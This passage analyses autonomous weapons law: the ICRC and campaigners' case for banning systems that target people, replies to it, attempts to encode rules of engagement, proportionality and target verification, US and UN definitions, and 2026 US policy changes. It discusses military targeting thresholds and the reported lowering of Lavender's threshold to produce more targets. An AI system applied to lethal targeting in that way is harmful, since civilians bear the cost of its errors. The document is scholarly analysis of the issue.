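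The two sides might still disagree about who counts as a member. In Article 36's summary of the law, members of a non-state armed group lose their protection only if they have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role in the fighting. The military's statement refers simply to members of groups such as Hamas's military wing. A bookkeeper for that wing might be a lawful target under the military's description but not under Article 36's.

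All these accounts describe Lavender and the Gospel as decision-support systems, and Human Rights Watch states that they are not autonomous weapons. But an autonomous weapon that attacked members of an armed group would need some version of the same labels, features and threshold, and it would attack without even the 20-second check.

### The argument for a ban

The ICRC and many campaigners want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Their argument from unreliable recognition runs roughly as follows.

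1. An attack on a person is lawful only if, at that moment, the person is a combatant or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, and is not wounded, sick or surrendering.
2. Whether this is so depends on intentions and context, which a fixed pattern of sensor data cannot reliably represent.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon must judge the legality of every strike at activation, before anyone knows who will trigger it.
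4. In realistic combat, such a weapon would therefore carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks.

The ICRC adds that if such weapons could not recognise surrender or injury, using them in swarms could also break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm might keep striking wounded soldiers until none survived.

The argument from dignity applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake. Its first premise is that killing someone can be acceptable only if a person has considered the reasons for killing that individual. Article 36 stresses that soldiers may choose not to attack someone who fits the description of a valid target. The second premise is that nobody makes this choice when a weapon strikes whoever matches its profile. *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), a briefing paper from the international campaign Stop Killer Robots,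 calls reducing people to data in this way "digital dehumanisation".

This argument would also count against artillery, because an artillery crew doesn't consider each enemy soldier individually either. Supporters can reply that the crew's commander decides to fire at a particular place and time, and can stop if the soldiers there raise a white flag. That is a real difference, but it concerns control over the attack more than respect for each victim.

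The argument from bias is that profiles of people often rely on characteristics such as age and sex, so civilians who share those characteristics with fighters have less protection than other civilians. Article 36 makes this point about "military-age" men and signature strikes, and notes that the law of war prohibits adverse distinction on grounds such as sex, race and religion. The reported check on Lavender's output is another example, because it could catch the mistake when a woman was wrongly marked but not when a man was. Stop Killer Robots also cites a warning from a United Nations expert on disability rights that a weapon may be unable to determine whether a disabled person's assistive device makes them a threat.

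Developers can correct some biases if they can find them. To find them, they need to know which of the people a system marked as targets were civilians, and in a war nobody may ever establish this.

### Replies to the argument

#### Some places contain no civilians

If an army keeps civilians out of an area, the weapon doesn't need to recognise them. For the border gun, a good fence and clear warnings would prevent many false matches. But they would not help a soldier who enters the strip and then surrenders or collapses from a wound. Article 36 is also concerned that people inside such a zone may have to prove they are not targets, although the law puts the burden on the attacker.

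Armies can also be wrong about whether an area is empty. In October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza and followed their movements through their phones. Human Rights Watch describes a map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks, coloured according to how many residents had left. Officers told journalists that this information affected what they could do in each place and which weapons they used. But the phone locations were approximate, and Israel had cut the power lines people needed to charge their phones, so a block could look empty when residents with dead phones were still there.

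#### People make mistakes too

Soldiers have killed many civilians out of fear or anger, or because they misread signs, as at the checkpoints in Afghanistan. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If a machine attacked fewer protected people than soldiers did in the same situations, a ban would lead to more deaths.

This is a strong reply to the argument from recognition, but it needs evidence. Lavender's reported 90% accuracy doesn't show how often officers would have been wrong about the same people. A fair comparison would also need to include surrendering and wounded fighters, and count how many people each error affects. A soldier's mistake usually endangers the people in front of him, while a badly chosen feature endangers everyone who has it, wherever an army uses the profile.

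The campaign group Article 36 is wary of promises that future technology will solve the problem, because it thinks applying the law requires moral judgement and not just calculation. This argument does not address the view that only the number of wrongful deaths matters. If machines became clearly better than soldiers at avoiding such deaths, the case for a ban would depend mostly on dignity.

#### Existing law is enough

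The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and surrendering soldiers, whatever weapon the attacker uses. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore newly forbid only uses that comply with these rules, and opponents of a ban can ask why a treaty should forbid those.

The ICRC agrees that existing law applies, but wants clearer limits for the people who develop and use these weapons. Its main precedent is landmines. States first tried restrictions and precautions, but anti-personnel mines kept harming civilians, so many states later banned them. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also be easier to apply early, since a developer can tell whether a weapon is meant to do this long before anyone can judge a particular strike.

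But a ban on targeting people would still leave many people at risk. A weapon that attacks tanks also kills their crews, including anyone trying to surrender. For reasons like this, Article 36 supports the ban but considers it not enough on its own.

### Positions on a ban

In its 2026 paper, the ICRC recommends that a treaty prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. It cites current practice and the advantage of acting early, the same reasons it gives for proposing to limit targets to objects that are military by nature. Stop Killer Robots calls for the same prohibition, and for rules that ensure "meaningful human control" over all other autonomous weapons. Its 2023 paper names Austria and Palestine among the states that had proposed a ban on targeting people.

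More states have endorsed a weaker principle that does not require them to accept a ban. In 2022, 70 states jointly declared that people must exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement when they use such weapons.

Others prefer a narrower ban on targeting people, or no ban. A 2019 German army paper, which Article 36 discusses, raised particular concern about autonomous weapons intended mainly for use against people, but suggested that banning a tightly defined class of lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough. The 2023 US directive does not ban targeting people. The text that states agreed on in September 2026 is not binding. Anti-personnel mines are therefore the only autonomous weapons against people that a treaty bans as a class, and that treaty binds only the states that have joined it.

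## What a match with the criteria leaves to be judged

A ban on targeting people would still allow weapons that attack objects. Even when a commander has ordered attacks on missile launchers and the weapon has found one, whether attacking it is lawful depends on more than its type. Some of the relevant facts do not exist yet when the commander gives the order.

The following order is invented:

> Between 10:00 and 12:00, attack launchers of type L in the area between the river and the motorway. Do not attack anything within 500 metres of the hospital or the village. Make no more than four attacks. Abort an attack if civilians come within 150 metres of the target, or if headquarters sends a recall.

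### The order as a list of conditions

Written as a formula, the weapon may attack an object x at time t only if

type(x) ∧ area(x) ∧ hours(t) ∧ zones(x) ∧ count(t) ∧ no-abort(x, t) ∧ objective(x, t) ∧ proportionate(x, t) ∧ precautions(x, t)

where ∧ means "and". The first six conditions come from the order. The last three come from the law of war and apply whether or not the commander writes them down.

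| Condition | What it requires | Can software compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| type | x is a launcher of type L | Only through a target profile, which can be wrong |
| area | x is between the river and the motorway | Yes |
| hours | It is between 10:00 and 12:00 | Yes |
| zones | x is more than 500 metres from the hospital and the village | Yes, if the map is right |
| count | The weapon has made fewer than four attacks | Yes |
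| no-abort | No civilians are near x, and no recall has arrived | The recall, yes; the civilians need evaluation |
| objective | x is a military objective at this moment | Needs evaluation |
| proportionate | The expected civilian harm is not excessive | Needs evaluation |
| precautions | The attackers have done what is feasible to spare civilians | Needs evaluation |

The weapon attacks only if every condition is met. A commander who is unsure can therefore add conditions, which may prevent some attacks but can't cause new ones.

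A condition that software can compute may still fail to do what the commander wanted. The excluded zones protect the village as it appears on the map. If the villagers flee at 10:30 to a barn outside those zones, a launcher next to the barn still meets the condition.

The limit on the number of attacks caps the damage, but it doesn't make any single attack more reliable. If nine in ten matches are launchers and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one attack hits something else is 34% for four attacks and 65% for ten. Weapons that share the limit can't count each other's attacks if they lose their radio links, so the commander would have to give each weapon its own share in advance.

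The abort condition is harder to apply than it looks, because launchers have crews and the weapon would have to distinguish them from civilians. The commander could simplify the check by changing "civilians" to "anyone", but the weapon would then abort its attack on every launcher whose crew was standing beside it.

### Encoding law and rules of engagement

The best-known early attempt to make software enforce the legal conditions as well is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The rest of the robot's software proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal before any command reaches the weapon. It holds a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a list of obligations from the mission's orders. It permits force only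 if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. It also searches the available weapons and ways of using them for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to its surroundings.

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype of the governor in computer simulations. In one, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked it from firing because of their location. This showed that software can apply a prohibition once it has the relevant facts, but not that a real drone could establish those facts, such as who the people in the cemetery were.

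*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar as part of a general scheme for tying AI systems to legally responsible people. A military planner would write an order in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with fixed rules that a computer can run. Each rule states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and what notice the system must give. For the invented order, one rule might be: "If the time is after 12:00, forbid any attack and report that the order has expired." The scheme records the officer who approves the plan as the person who set its limits.

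The machine would check each action against these rules before carrying it out. The check could allow the action, block it or refer it to a commander, and planners could require several officers to approve certain kinds of attack. In physical systems, a separate chip would enforce the rules, so they would still apply if the radio link failed. A recall could not reach the machine until the link returned, but the machine would have no authority to act outside the area, time and target types set in the plan.

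Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone that flies in mountains where it is likely to lose contact. The drone will not carry out any manoeuvre outside its rules, and it sends back a record of its checks when the link returns. They leave applying their scheme to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list testing among the open questions, so this example is much weaker evidence than even Arkin's simulations.

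The scheme looks promising for the simple conditions in the invented order, since a separate chip could stop the weapon at noon even if the main software had a fault. But Blycha and colleagues also claim that encoding the rules of engagement and the commander's intent would apply the commander's judgement to each attack. More accurately, it would apply the commander's instructions. Those instructions rest on a judgement about the circumstances the commander foresaw, and nobody repeats that judgement when a launcher turns up next to a barn full of villagers.

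The same limit applies to information. Under the proposal, a weapon could reject intelligence whose source or integrity it could not verify. A digital fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a photograph since an analyst registered it, but not that the analyst was right to label the vehicle in it a launcher.

### Why proportionality resists encoding

The rule of proportionality requires comparing the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage, which have no common unit. Software can help estimate the harm. NATO staff already estimate collateral damage when they plan attacks, partly by calculating from a weapon's effects and the distance to nearby buildings. But someone must still decide whether the harm is excessive relative to the military advantage.

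Suppose the weapon finds two launchers of type L, each beside a farmhouse where four people live. One is loaded and about to fire at a city, while the other has no missiles or fuel. The expected civilian harm is the same, but destroying the first launcher brings a far greater military advantage. A rule that permits any attack expected to kill fewer than a fixed number of civilians would permit both attacks or neither.

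Programmers could add more inputs, such as whether the launcher is loaded. But they would need to weight each one, and there is no agreed table of how many civilian deaths destroying a loaded launcher would justify. The weights might also need to change during the two hours, for example if the enemy agreed to a ceasefire at 11:00. A fixed limit on civilian deaths is easy to encode because it ignores almost everything about the particular attack. The Israeli officers who described Lavender reported a crude rule like this, a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, although the Israeli military says it assesses each strike separately.

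Sari finds near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and that current AI cannot make the judgements about context and value that the rule requires. He also argues that if the weapon chooses the target, the proportionality assessment cannot be complete before launch. The rule concerns an attack on a specific military objective, and nobody can estimate the harm or the advantage without knowing what the target is and what is around it.

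He considers three ways for commanders to comply. People could make the assessment after the weapon has found a target, but the weapon would have to send them sensor data, and waiting for an answer would slow it down. The weapon could make the assessment itself, but current technology cannot do this well enough. Or designers could program the weapon to break off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, so that nobody has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

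The abort condition in the invented order takes this last approach. It requires less of the technology, but Sari points out that it severely limits what the weapon can do. He adds that avoiding all harm to civilian objects is harder than avoiding harm to civilians, since a barn or a power line may be close to almost any launcher. An abort rule that covered these objects would also be stricter than the law, which may allow an attacker to damage an empty barn to destroy a loaded launcher. An enemy who learned of the rule could protect his launchers by parking them beside barns. The weapon can also abort only for civilians it detects, so it might still attack when there are people inside a barn.

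Under Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who can gain a similar advantage from attacking any of several military objectives must also choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. This rule may apply if the weapon finds three launchers and has one attack left. The operator could have set the weapon beforehand to prioritize launchers far from houses, but could not have compared these three.

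### Target verification

Before anyone weighs civilian harm, there has to be a lawful target. The duty of target verification comes from Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. People who plan an attack, or decide to carry it out, must do everything feasible to confirm that its target is lawful. Sari breaks this duty into four elements:

- gathering information about the target and its circumstances,
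- assessing how reliable that information is,
- characterising the target legally, by deciding whether it is a military objective that the law permits them to attack, and
- individuating the target, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one they have assessed.

For the invented order, staff might gather satellite pictures, scouts' reports and records of enemy movements. They would then ask how old the pictures are, whether the reports are independent, and whether the enemy is using decoys. A legal adviser could conclude that enemy launchers of type L are military objectives by nature. All of this can happen before 10:00, but nobody will yet have confirmed that the vehicle the weapon finds at 11:20 is such a launcher.

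Sari's argument rests on this last element. He writes that classifying mobile rocket launchers as military objectives doesn't establish whether the thing a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. The treaty requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean particular people or objects. At activation, the operator doesn't know which object the weapon will select and so cannot yet complete the verification.

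He supports this reading with drafts of the treaty, military manuals and judgments. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, an international tribunal looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. An assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. In *Dragomir Milošević*, appeal judges refused to accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful. By the same reasoning, drawing a box on a map between the river and the motorway does not make the vehicles inside it lawful targets.

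The duty lasts until the attack begins. The British military manual tells forces to keep reviewing their target lists, because an enemy headquarters may stop being a military objective once its unit moves. The Norwegian manual requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. In the invented order, information gathered shortly before 10:00 may be almost two hours old by the time of the last attack.

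#### How certain must the attacker be?

The law requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not require certainty. States rejected an absolute duty when they negotiated the Protocol because commanders rarely have complete information. When judging what is feasible, commanders may consider the risk to their own troops and which reconnaissance aircraft are available.

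States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. According to Sari, Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief that the target is lawful, which rules out attacks based on mere speculation.

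These differences could affect a weapon's confidence threshold. In the earlier example where one vehicle in 1,000 was a launcher, 47% of matches were launchers at the medium threshold and 88% at the high one. Of the two, only the high threshold would pass the Norwegian test, at least on whether the object is a launcher. It is less clear whether 88% counts as reasonable certainty.

Sari thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the consequences of a wrong identification, so it is a mistake to look for one fixed level. An attacker might accept more doubt about a lone vehicle in the desert than about one outside a school. If this is right, whoever sets a single threshold for a whole area is making a legal judgement about every place in it.

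### Two ways to divide the work

Sari compares two simplified configurations to show how much target verification moves from people to the weapon. One is based on Harpy, a drone that attacks radars matching a stored library, and the other on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that uses a camera and machine learning to recognise targets.

In standard use of the SPICE-250, a pilot chooses the type of target and assigns a particular target to each weapon. Rafael, the manufacturer, leaves it to the user's policy and rules of engagement whether a weapon that cannot find its target may attack something else. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for mobile air defence systems and self-propelled artillery, ranks what it finds, divides its attacks among the targets and tracks each one until impact.

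| Element of verification | Modelled on Harpy | Modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People prepare the signal library; the weapon detects radar signals | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon checks each signal | People set the required certainty; the weapon scores each object |
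| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, for several kinds of target |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms a radar and attacks at once | The weapon classifies, ranks and tracks individual objects |

In both configurations, people decide beforehand which kinds of object are military objectives, and the weapon picks out the individual target. But Sari sees three reasons why the second weapon does more of the verification. It recognises targets by learned visual features that serve as proxies for the legally relevant facts, whereas Harpy detects the radar signal that defines its category of target. It also has to keep track of the right object between detecting and hitting it. And if it adjusted its own profiles or thresholds as it learned, it might change people's legal characterisation as well as apply it.

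The comparison seems right about the direction of change, but it seems to slightly overstate how directly Harpy's selection of individual targets follows from the operator's legal judgement. Sari describes the category as hostile radars and the defining feature as the hostile emission, but a matching signal may come from a friendly radar or a decoy. The selection follows directly from the operator's judgement only if the operator has good reason to believe that every matching signal in the area comes from an enemy radar.

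A weapon carrying out the invented order would be closer to the second configuration if it recognised launchers by camera. It would have only one category of target, but it would rely on learned features and, with four attacks available, might have to choose between launchers.

### May a machine do part of the legal work?

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. It argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so applying the law depends on human decisions. It adds that some duties expressly bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It also objects to saying that a weapon makes a decision, because a person always decides to launch it. This view is why it requires users to judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon.

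Sari objects that the technical and legal parts do not separate cleanly. When a weapon compares a vehicle with a launcher profile and checks whether the match is good enough, it does some of the information gathering and assessment that the law requires. Sari also objects that the user cannot finish verifying a target that nobody has found yet.

Sari argues that this leaves anyone who holds the ICRC's view with two options. One is to conclude that no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful, because people must do all the legal work before activation and part of it is impossible at that point. Some legal scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. The other option is to accept that a machine may carry out part of the assessment. Sari prefers this because Article 57 sets out who owes the duty but not what tools they must use to fulfil it.

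A defender of the ICRC could reply that the choice is unnecessary. The law requires only what is feasible, and at activation a commander can feasibly restrict the target, area and time so tightly that anything the weapon matches is very likely to be a lawful target. If the attack begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, those restrictions could be enough to meet the duty. If it begins only when the weapon selects an object, the duty would still apply after activation, and more checks may be feasible before the selection. Legal scholars disagree about when such an attack begins, so the treaty's wording alone may not settle the dispute.

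The ICRC's view is that commanders should narrow the order if it is unclear whether every match would be lawful. In Sari's view, they could also rely on a better weapon or on procedures that bring people back in after launch. His view describes more accurately what happens between activation and the strike, but it risks leading people to treat a match as completed verification. A machine can hold fire when its match score is too low, which is one way to apply the legal presumption in cases of doubt. But the score may not reflect something the designers never thought to measure, such as a white sheet tied to the launcher.

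In June 2026, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons issued a draft whose paragraph 12A refers to "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that this could mean that people must make every legal assessment themselves, or only that a person must be responsible for the assessments.

### How specific must an order be?

The problem of individuation would disappear if the commander chose the actual target. The invented order might then read "attack the three launchers photographed in the quarry at 09:40". The US Department of Defense would class a weapon restricted to such orders as semi-autonomous, because an operator has selected individual targets or a "specific target group". Its directive defines this as a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". The original order gives only a type of target, "launchers of type L", which is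 not a specific target group, so carrying it out would require an autonomous weapon.

The distinction is clear while the group stays together. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft found twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. According to Just Security, this would arguably break the link to the commander's original judgement, and it would be unclear who was responsible if an attack then broke the law of war.

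Suppose a formation of twelve tanks scatters, and each tank can drive at 18 kilometres per hour. After twenty minutes they could be anywhere within 6 kilometres of where they started, an area of about 113 square kilometres. If there is also one other tank of the same model for every 10 square kilometres, the area contains about eleven others, so only about half of the tanks the drones find will belong to the original formation.

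If the drones can recognise only the model of tank, their instructions have in effect changed from "these twelve tanks" to "any tank of this model within 6 kilometres". The directive does not count a type of target as a specific group, which suggests that the drones would then be working as autonomous weapons, even if their software had not changed. Just Security does not discuss this exclusion. If the drones could follow each of the twelve tanks from the moment the commander chose them, the group would still be specific even after it had scattered.

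This classification does not determine whether the attack is lawful. The eleven other tanks may also belong to the enemy, and attacking them may be just as lawful, but nobody selected them or checked what was around them. If some belong to a friendly unit, the commander's knowledge of the original formation does not protect them.

The directive partly addresses the problem for homing munitions that find their target after launch. It counts them as semi-autonomous if users follow procedures that maximise the probability that, when the sensor switches on, the only targets it can detect are the ones the operator selected. The category therefore depends on timing and tactics as well as design. A missile that arrives after one minute may qualify, while a drone with the same sensor that arrives after twenty may not. The directive gives no minimum probability. Just Security has called on the Pentagon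 to clarify how tightly bounded a target group must be, and the White House has ordered a review of the directive. Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence of an updated directive by late 2026.

### The UN draft and the words "identify" and "select"

The June 2026 draft from the UN expert group makes a similar distinction. Its paragraph 1 covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without their operator intervening. Under paragraph 1A, a system can be autonomous even if people determine the set of potential targets or their characteristics beforehand, but not if those who plan, approve or execute the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" for it.

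The invented order would fall within paragraph 1, because the commander has determined the characteristics of potential targets and the weapon finds the individual launchers. The order for the three launchers in the quarry would fall outside that paragraph.

| | American directive | UN draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine does | Selects and engages targets | Identifies, selects and engages a target |
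| Who can choose the specific target instead | An operator | Anyone planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack |
| Is a type of target specific enough? | No, explicitly | Apparently not, because people may set characteristics without excluding the system |
| Examples of a specific group | A particular flight, formation or flotilla | None in these paragraphs |

The UN wording leaves more room for argument about groups. A commander who orders attacks on "all launchers between the river and the motorway" has determined a set of potential targets, so the definition covers the system. But a state that wanted to avoid the definition might claim that this set is a "group of targets", and that the system is therefore not covered. The American sentence that excludes types of target would prevent much of this argument. Neither text explains what happens when a specific group scatters.

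The dispute over the verbs began as an attempt to say which parts of an attack matter most when a machine performs them. In 2015, the ICRC defined selecting a target broadly, to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. The American directive also treats selection as a kind of identification. In the UN talks, however, the word "identify" has come and gone:

| Date | How the UN text described the functions |
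|---|---|
| 2019 | identification, selection or engagement |
| August 2024 | identify, select and engage |
| November 2024 | identify and/or select, and engage |
| May 2025 | select and engage |
| December 2025 and June 2026 | identify, select and engage |

If a definition joins functions with "and", a system must perform all of them itself to count as autonomous, so adding a function can narrow the category. Some states want a narrow category because they fear that a broad one would cover weapons that forces already use lawfully, such as homing missiles. Others fear a loophole in which "select" means only the final approval, and a developer could avoid the definition by adding a person who approves every match without looking at it.

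Delegates also use "identify" in at least five senses, Sari finds, and all of them could apply to the invented order. The weapon might identify a launcher by detecting that some object is there, by matching it to the launcher profile, or by recognising it as one particular launcher that an operator had chosen. People identify launchers as targets when they write the profile before launching the weapon. A lawyer might use "identify" to mean establishing that a launcher is a military objective. In September 2025 the group discussed a definition based on matching against a profile, but the word returned in the December text without the definition.

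Sari would drop "identify" and define "select" broadly enough to include it. In his view, both activities occur throughout the targeting process, and people always do part of each. He would keep paragraph 1A and ask which tasks people perform before activating the weapon and which they leave to it.

This would make it harder to exclude a system from the definition by giving a person one narrow step. States would still have to decide how much that person must do. If an operator looks at the camera picture of each launcher, checks for civilians and is free to refuse, it makes sense to say that the operator selected the target. But if the operator sees only the word "launcher" and has two seconds to press a button, the weapon has in practice selected it.

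## Who sets the criteria

By the time an autonomous weapon matches anything, at least five groups of people have helped to decide what it will match. For the order to attack launchers of type L, their contributions might look like this (the details are invented):

| Who | What they set | In the launcher example |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Which broad kinds of target forces may attack | Missile forces, but not power stations |
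| Commanders and their lawyers | Rules of engagement and protected places | Nothing within 500 metres of the hospital |
| Procurement officials | What the weapon must be able to do | Find at least 90% of launchers |
| Engineers | Classes, training images and threshold | Any score above 0.8 counts as a launcher |
| Operators | Area, time and number of attacks | Between the river and the motorway, 10:00 to 12:00 |

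Political leaders, commanders and operators set target criteria. Procurement officials and engineers mostly shape the target profile, perhaps years before anyone knows where the weapon will be used.

### The formal layers

NATO's joint targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, covers the upper layers for alliance operations. The North Atlantic Council, on which every member government sits, approves target sets, which are broad categories such as air defences. Within these sets, the commander's staff find, develop and validate individual targets. They also keep a no-strike list of places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, and a restricted list of lawful targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. Each government can still stop its own forces from attacking a target the alliance has approved.

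This process works best when people nominate targets one at a time, because a lawyer can read the file on a particular bunker and object to attacking it. If the weapon finds the target itself, there is no such file, and the lawyer can review only the target description. The approvals cover target sets and individual targets, so a confidence threshold has no obvious place in them. The council could approve attacks on missile launchers without learning that the weapon also mistakes crane trucks for launchers.

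No-strike lists carry over to autonomous weapons more easily, but only for fixed sites. Software can turn a hospital's coordinates into an excluded zone, but it can't do that for an ambulance.

### How a threshold answers a commander's question

Suppose the procurement officials' requirement is that the weapon find at least 90% of launchers. In the earlier example, a region had 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 were launchers, and a classifier could run at three thresholds:

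| Threshold | Launchers found | Other vehicles matched |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 10 |
| Medium | 90 | 100 |
| Low | 99 | 999 |

The high threshold fails the requirement, so the engineers choose the medium one, which finds 20 more launchers but wrongly matches 90 more vehicles, or 4.5 for each extra launcher. The low threshold would find 9 more launchers than the medium one but wrongly match about 900 more vehicles, or 100 for each extra launcher.

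If the weapon attacks everything it matches, choosing the medium threshold means accepting attacks on 4.5 wrong vehicles for each additional launcher destroyed, but not accepting attacks on 100. A commander and a lawyer should make that choice, but here the threshold followed from a requirement that didn't mention other vehicles.

The cost also depends on the area. If Δs is the rise in the share of launchers found, Δf the rise in the share of other vehicles wrongly matched, and b the proportion of vehicles that are launchers, then

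extra false matches per extra launcher = Δf(1 − b) / (Δs × b)

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one makes Δs 0.2 and Δf 0.0009. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, this gives the 4.5 wrong vehicles per extra launcher above. The figure rises to 45 if one in 10,000 is a launcher, and falls below 0.1 if one in 20 is. An operator who moves the search from a launch site to the open countryside can therefore increase the number of wrong vehicles per extra launcher hundreds of times over, without changing the software. The engineer knows the threshold but doesn't know where the search will take place, and the operator who chooses the area may not know what the threshold is.

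Officials could reduce this problem by writing a limit on false matches into the requirement, along with the conditions in which it must hold. Engineers could also give commanders a table like the one above and let them choose the threshold. But commanders could then lower it to get more matches. The Israeli officer known as B. described officers doing this with Lavender when their superiors demanded more targets.

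### Senior approval in the United States

The US directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, brings some of these choices to senior officials. An autonomous weapon needs their approval before formal development and again before it is fielded, or made available for operational use. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

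Before development begins, reviewers must verify that the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to non-targets. The US Department of Defense explicitly includes the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" in this check. A new version needs its own review if its algorithms, intended targets, missions or surroundings differ so substantially that the earlier approval doesn't cover it.

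The directive doesn't specify whether a lower threshold counts as a substantial difference. In the example, lowering the threshold from high to medium produces ten times as many false matches, but the intended target is still "launchers of type L", so an official who compared only the written descriptions would see no change.

The directive also gives no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but a threshold for a whole type of weapon can't determine what is acceptable in a particular location.

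Many weapons do not need the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are those that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects are also exempt if an operator supervises them. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this last exemption, so the review would probably not have covered the broad missile criteria that the Tornado met in 2003. Exempt weapons still go through testing and the ordinary procurement process. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

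A policy choice can decide whether a weapon falls under the review. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as needing only a supervising operator, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each attack. In that mode the drone works as a semi-autonomous weapon, although its technology might allow more autonomy.

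The directive's central standard is that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left this phrase vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the circumstances. According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that American forces may not currently deploy fully autonomous offensive weapons. That reading seems too strong, because the text bans no such weapon and allows one to be approved after a review. It may describe practice accurately, but outsiders can't easily check. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

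Some evidence comes from the lower-level officials who write requirements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The principles are only guidance from a 2021 memo. The office that teaches them had filled three of its ten posts by February, so officials who wanted help with a requirement may have had nobody to ask.

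### The 2026 changes

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. "Secretary of War" is the Secretary of Defense, whose department has used Department of War as a second name since September 2025. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, but also for testing and for systems that people can control. It leaves commanders and agency heads accountable for the results.

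The 90 days ended on 3 September, apparently without a public update. The department may have revised the directive without publishing it, but the 2023 version is still the latest one available to the public.

In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that the 90-day deadline left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. He also asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets, from causing friendly fire. Annual reviews could let the department correct mistakes sooner, but they could also make it harder for procurement officials to know which rules a weapon will have to meet when it is finished.

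The Pentagon approved a revised version of its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes how American forces decide what to attack. It is unclassified but not available to the public. A new chapter describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

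These are predictions and do not authorise any weapon. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. But staff officers learn their work from doctrine, so a chapter like this may influence what they ask suppliers to build.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older automatic weapons such as Phalanx.

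In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. The command doesn't exist yet, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that planners aim to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. She wrote that a new command of this kind needs authorisation by law. But according to a more detailed account, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law, though the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

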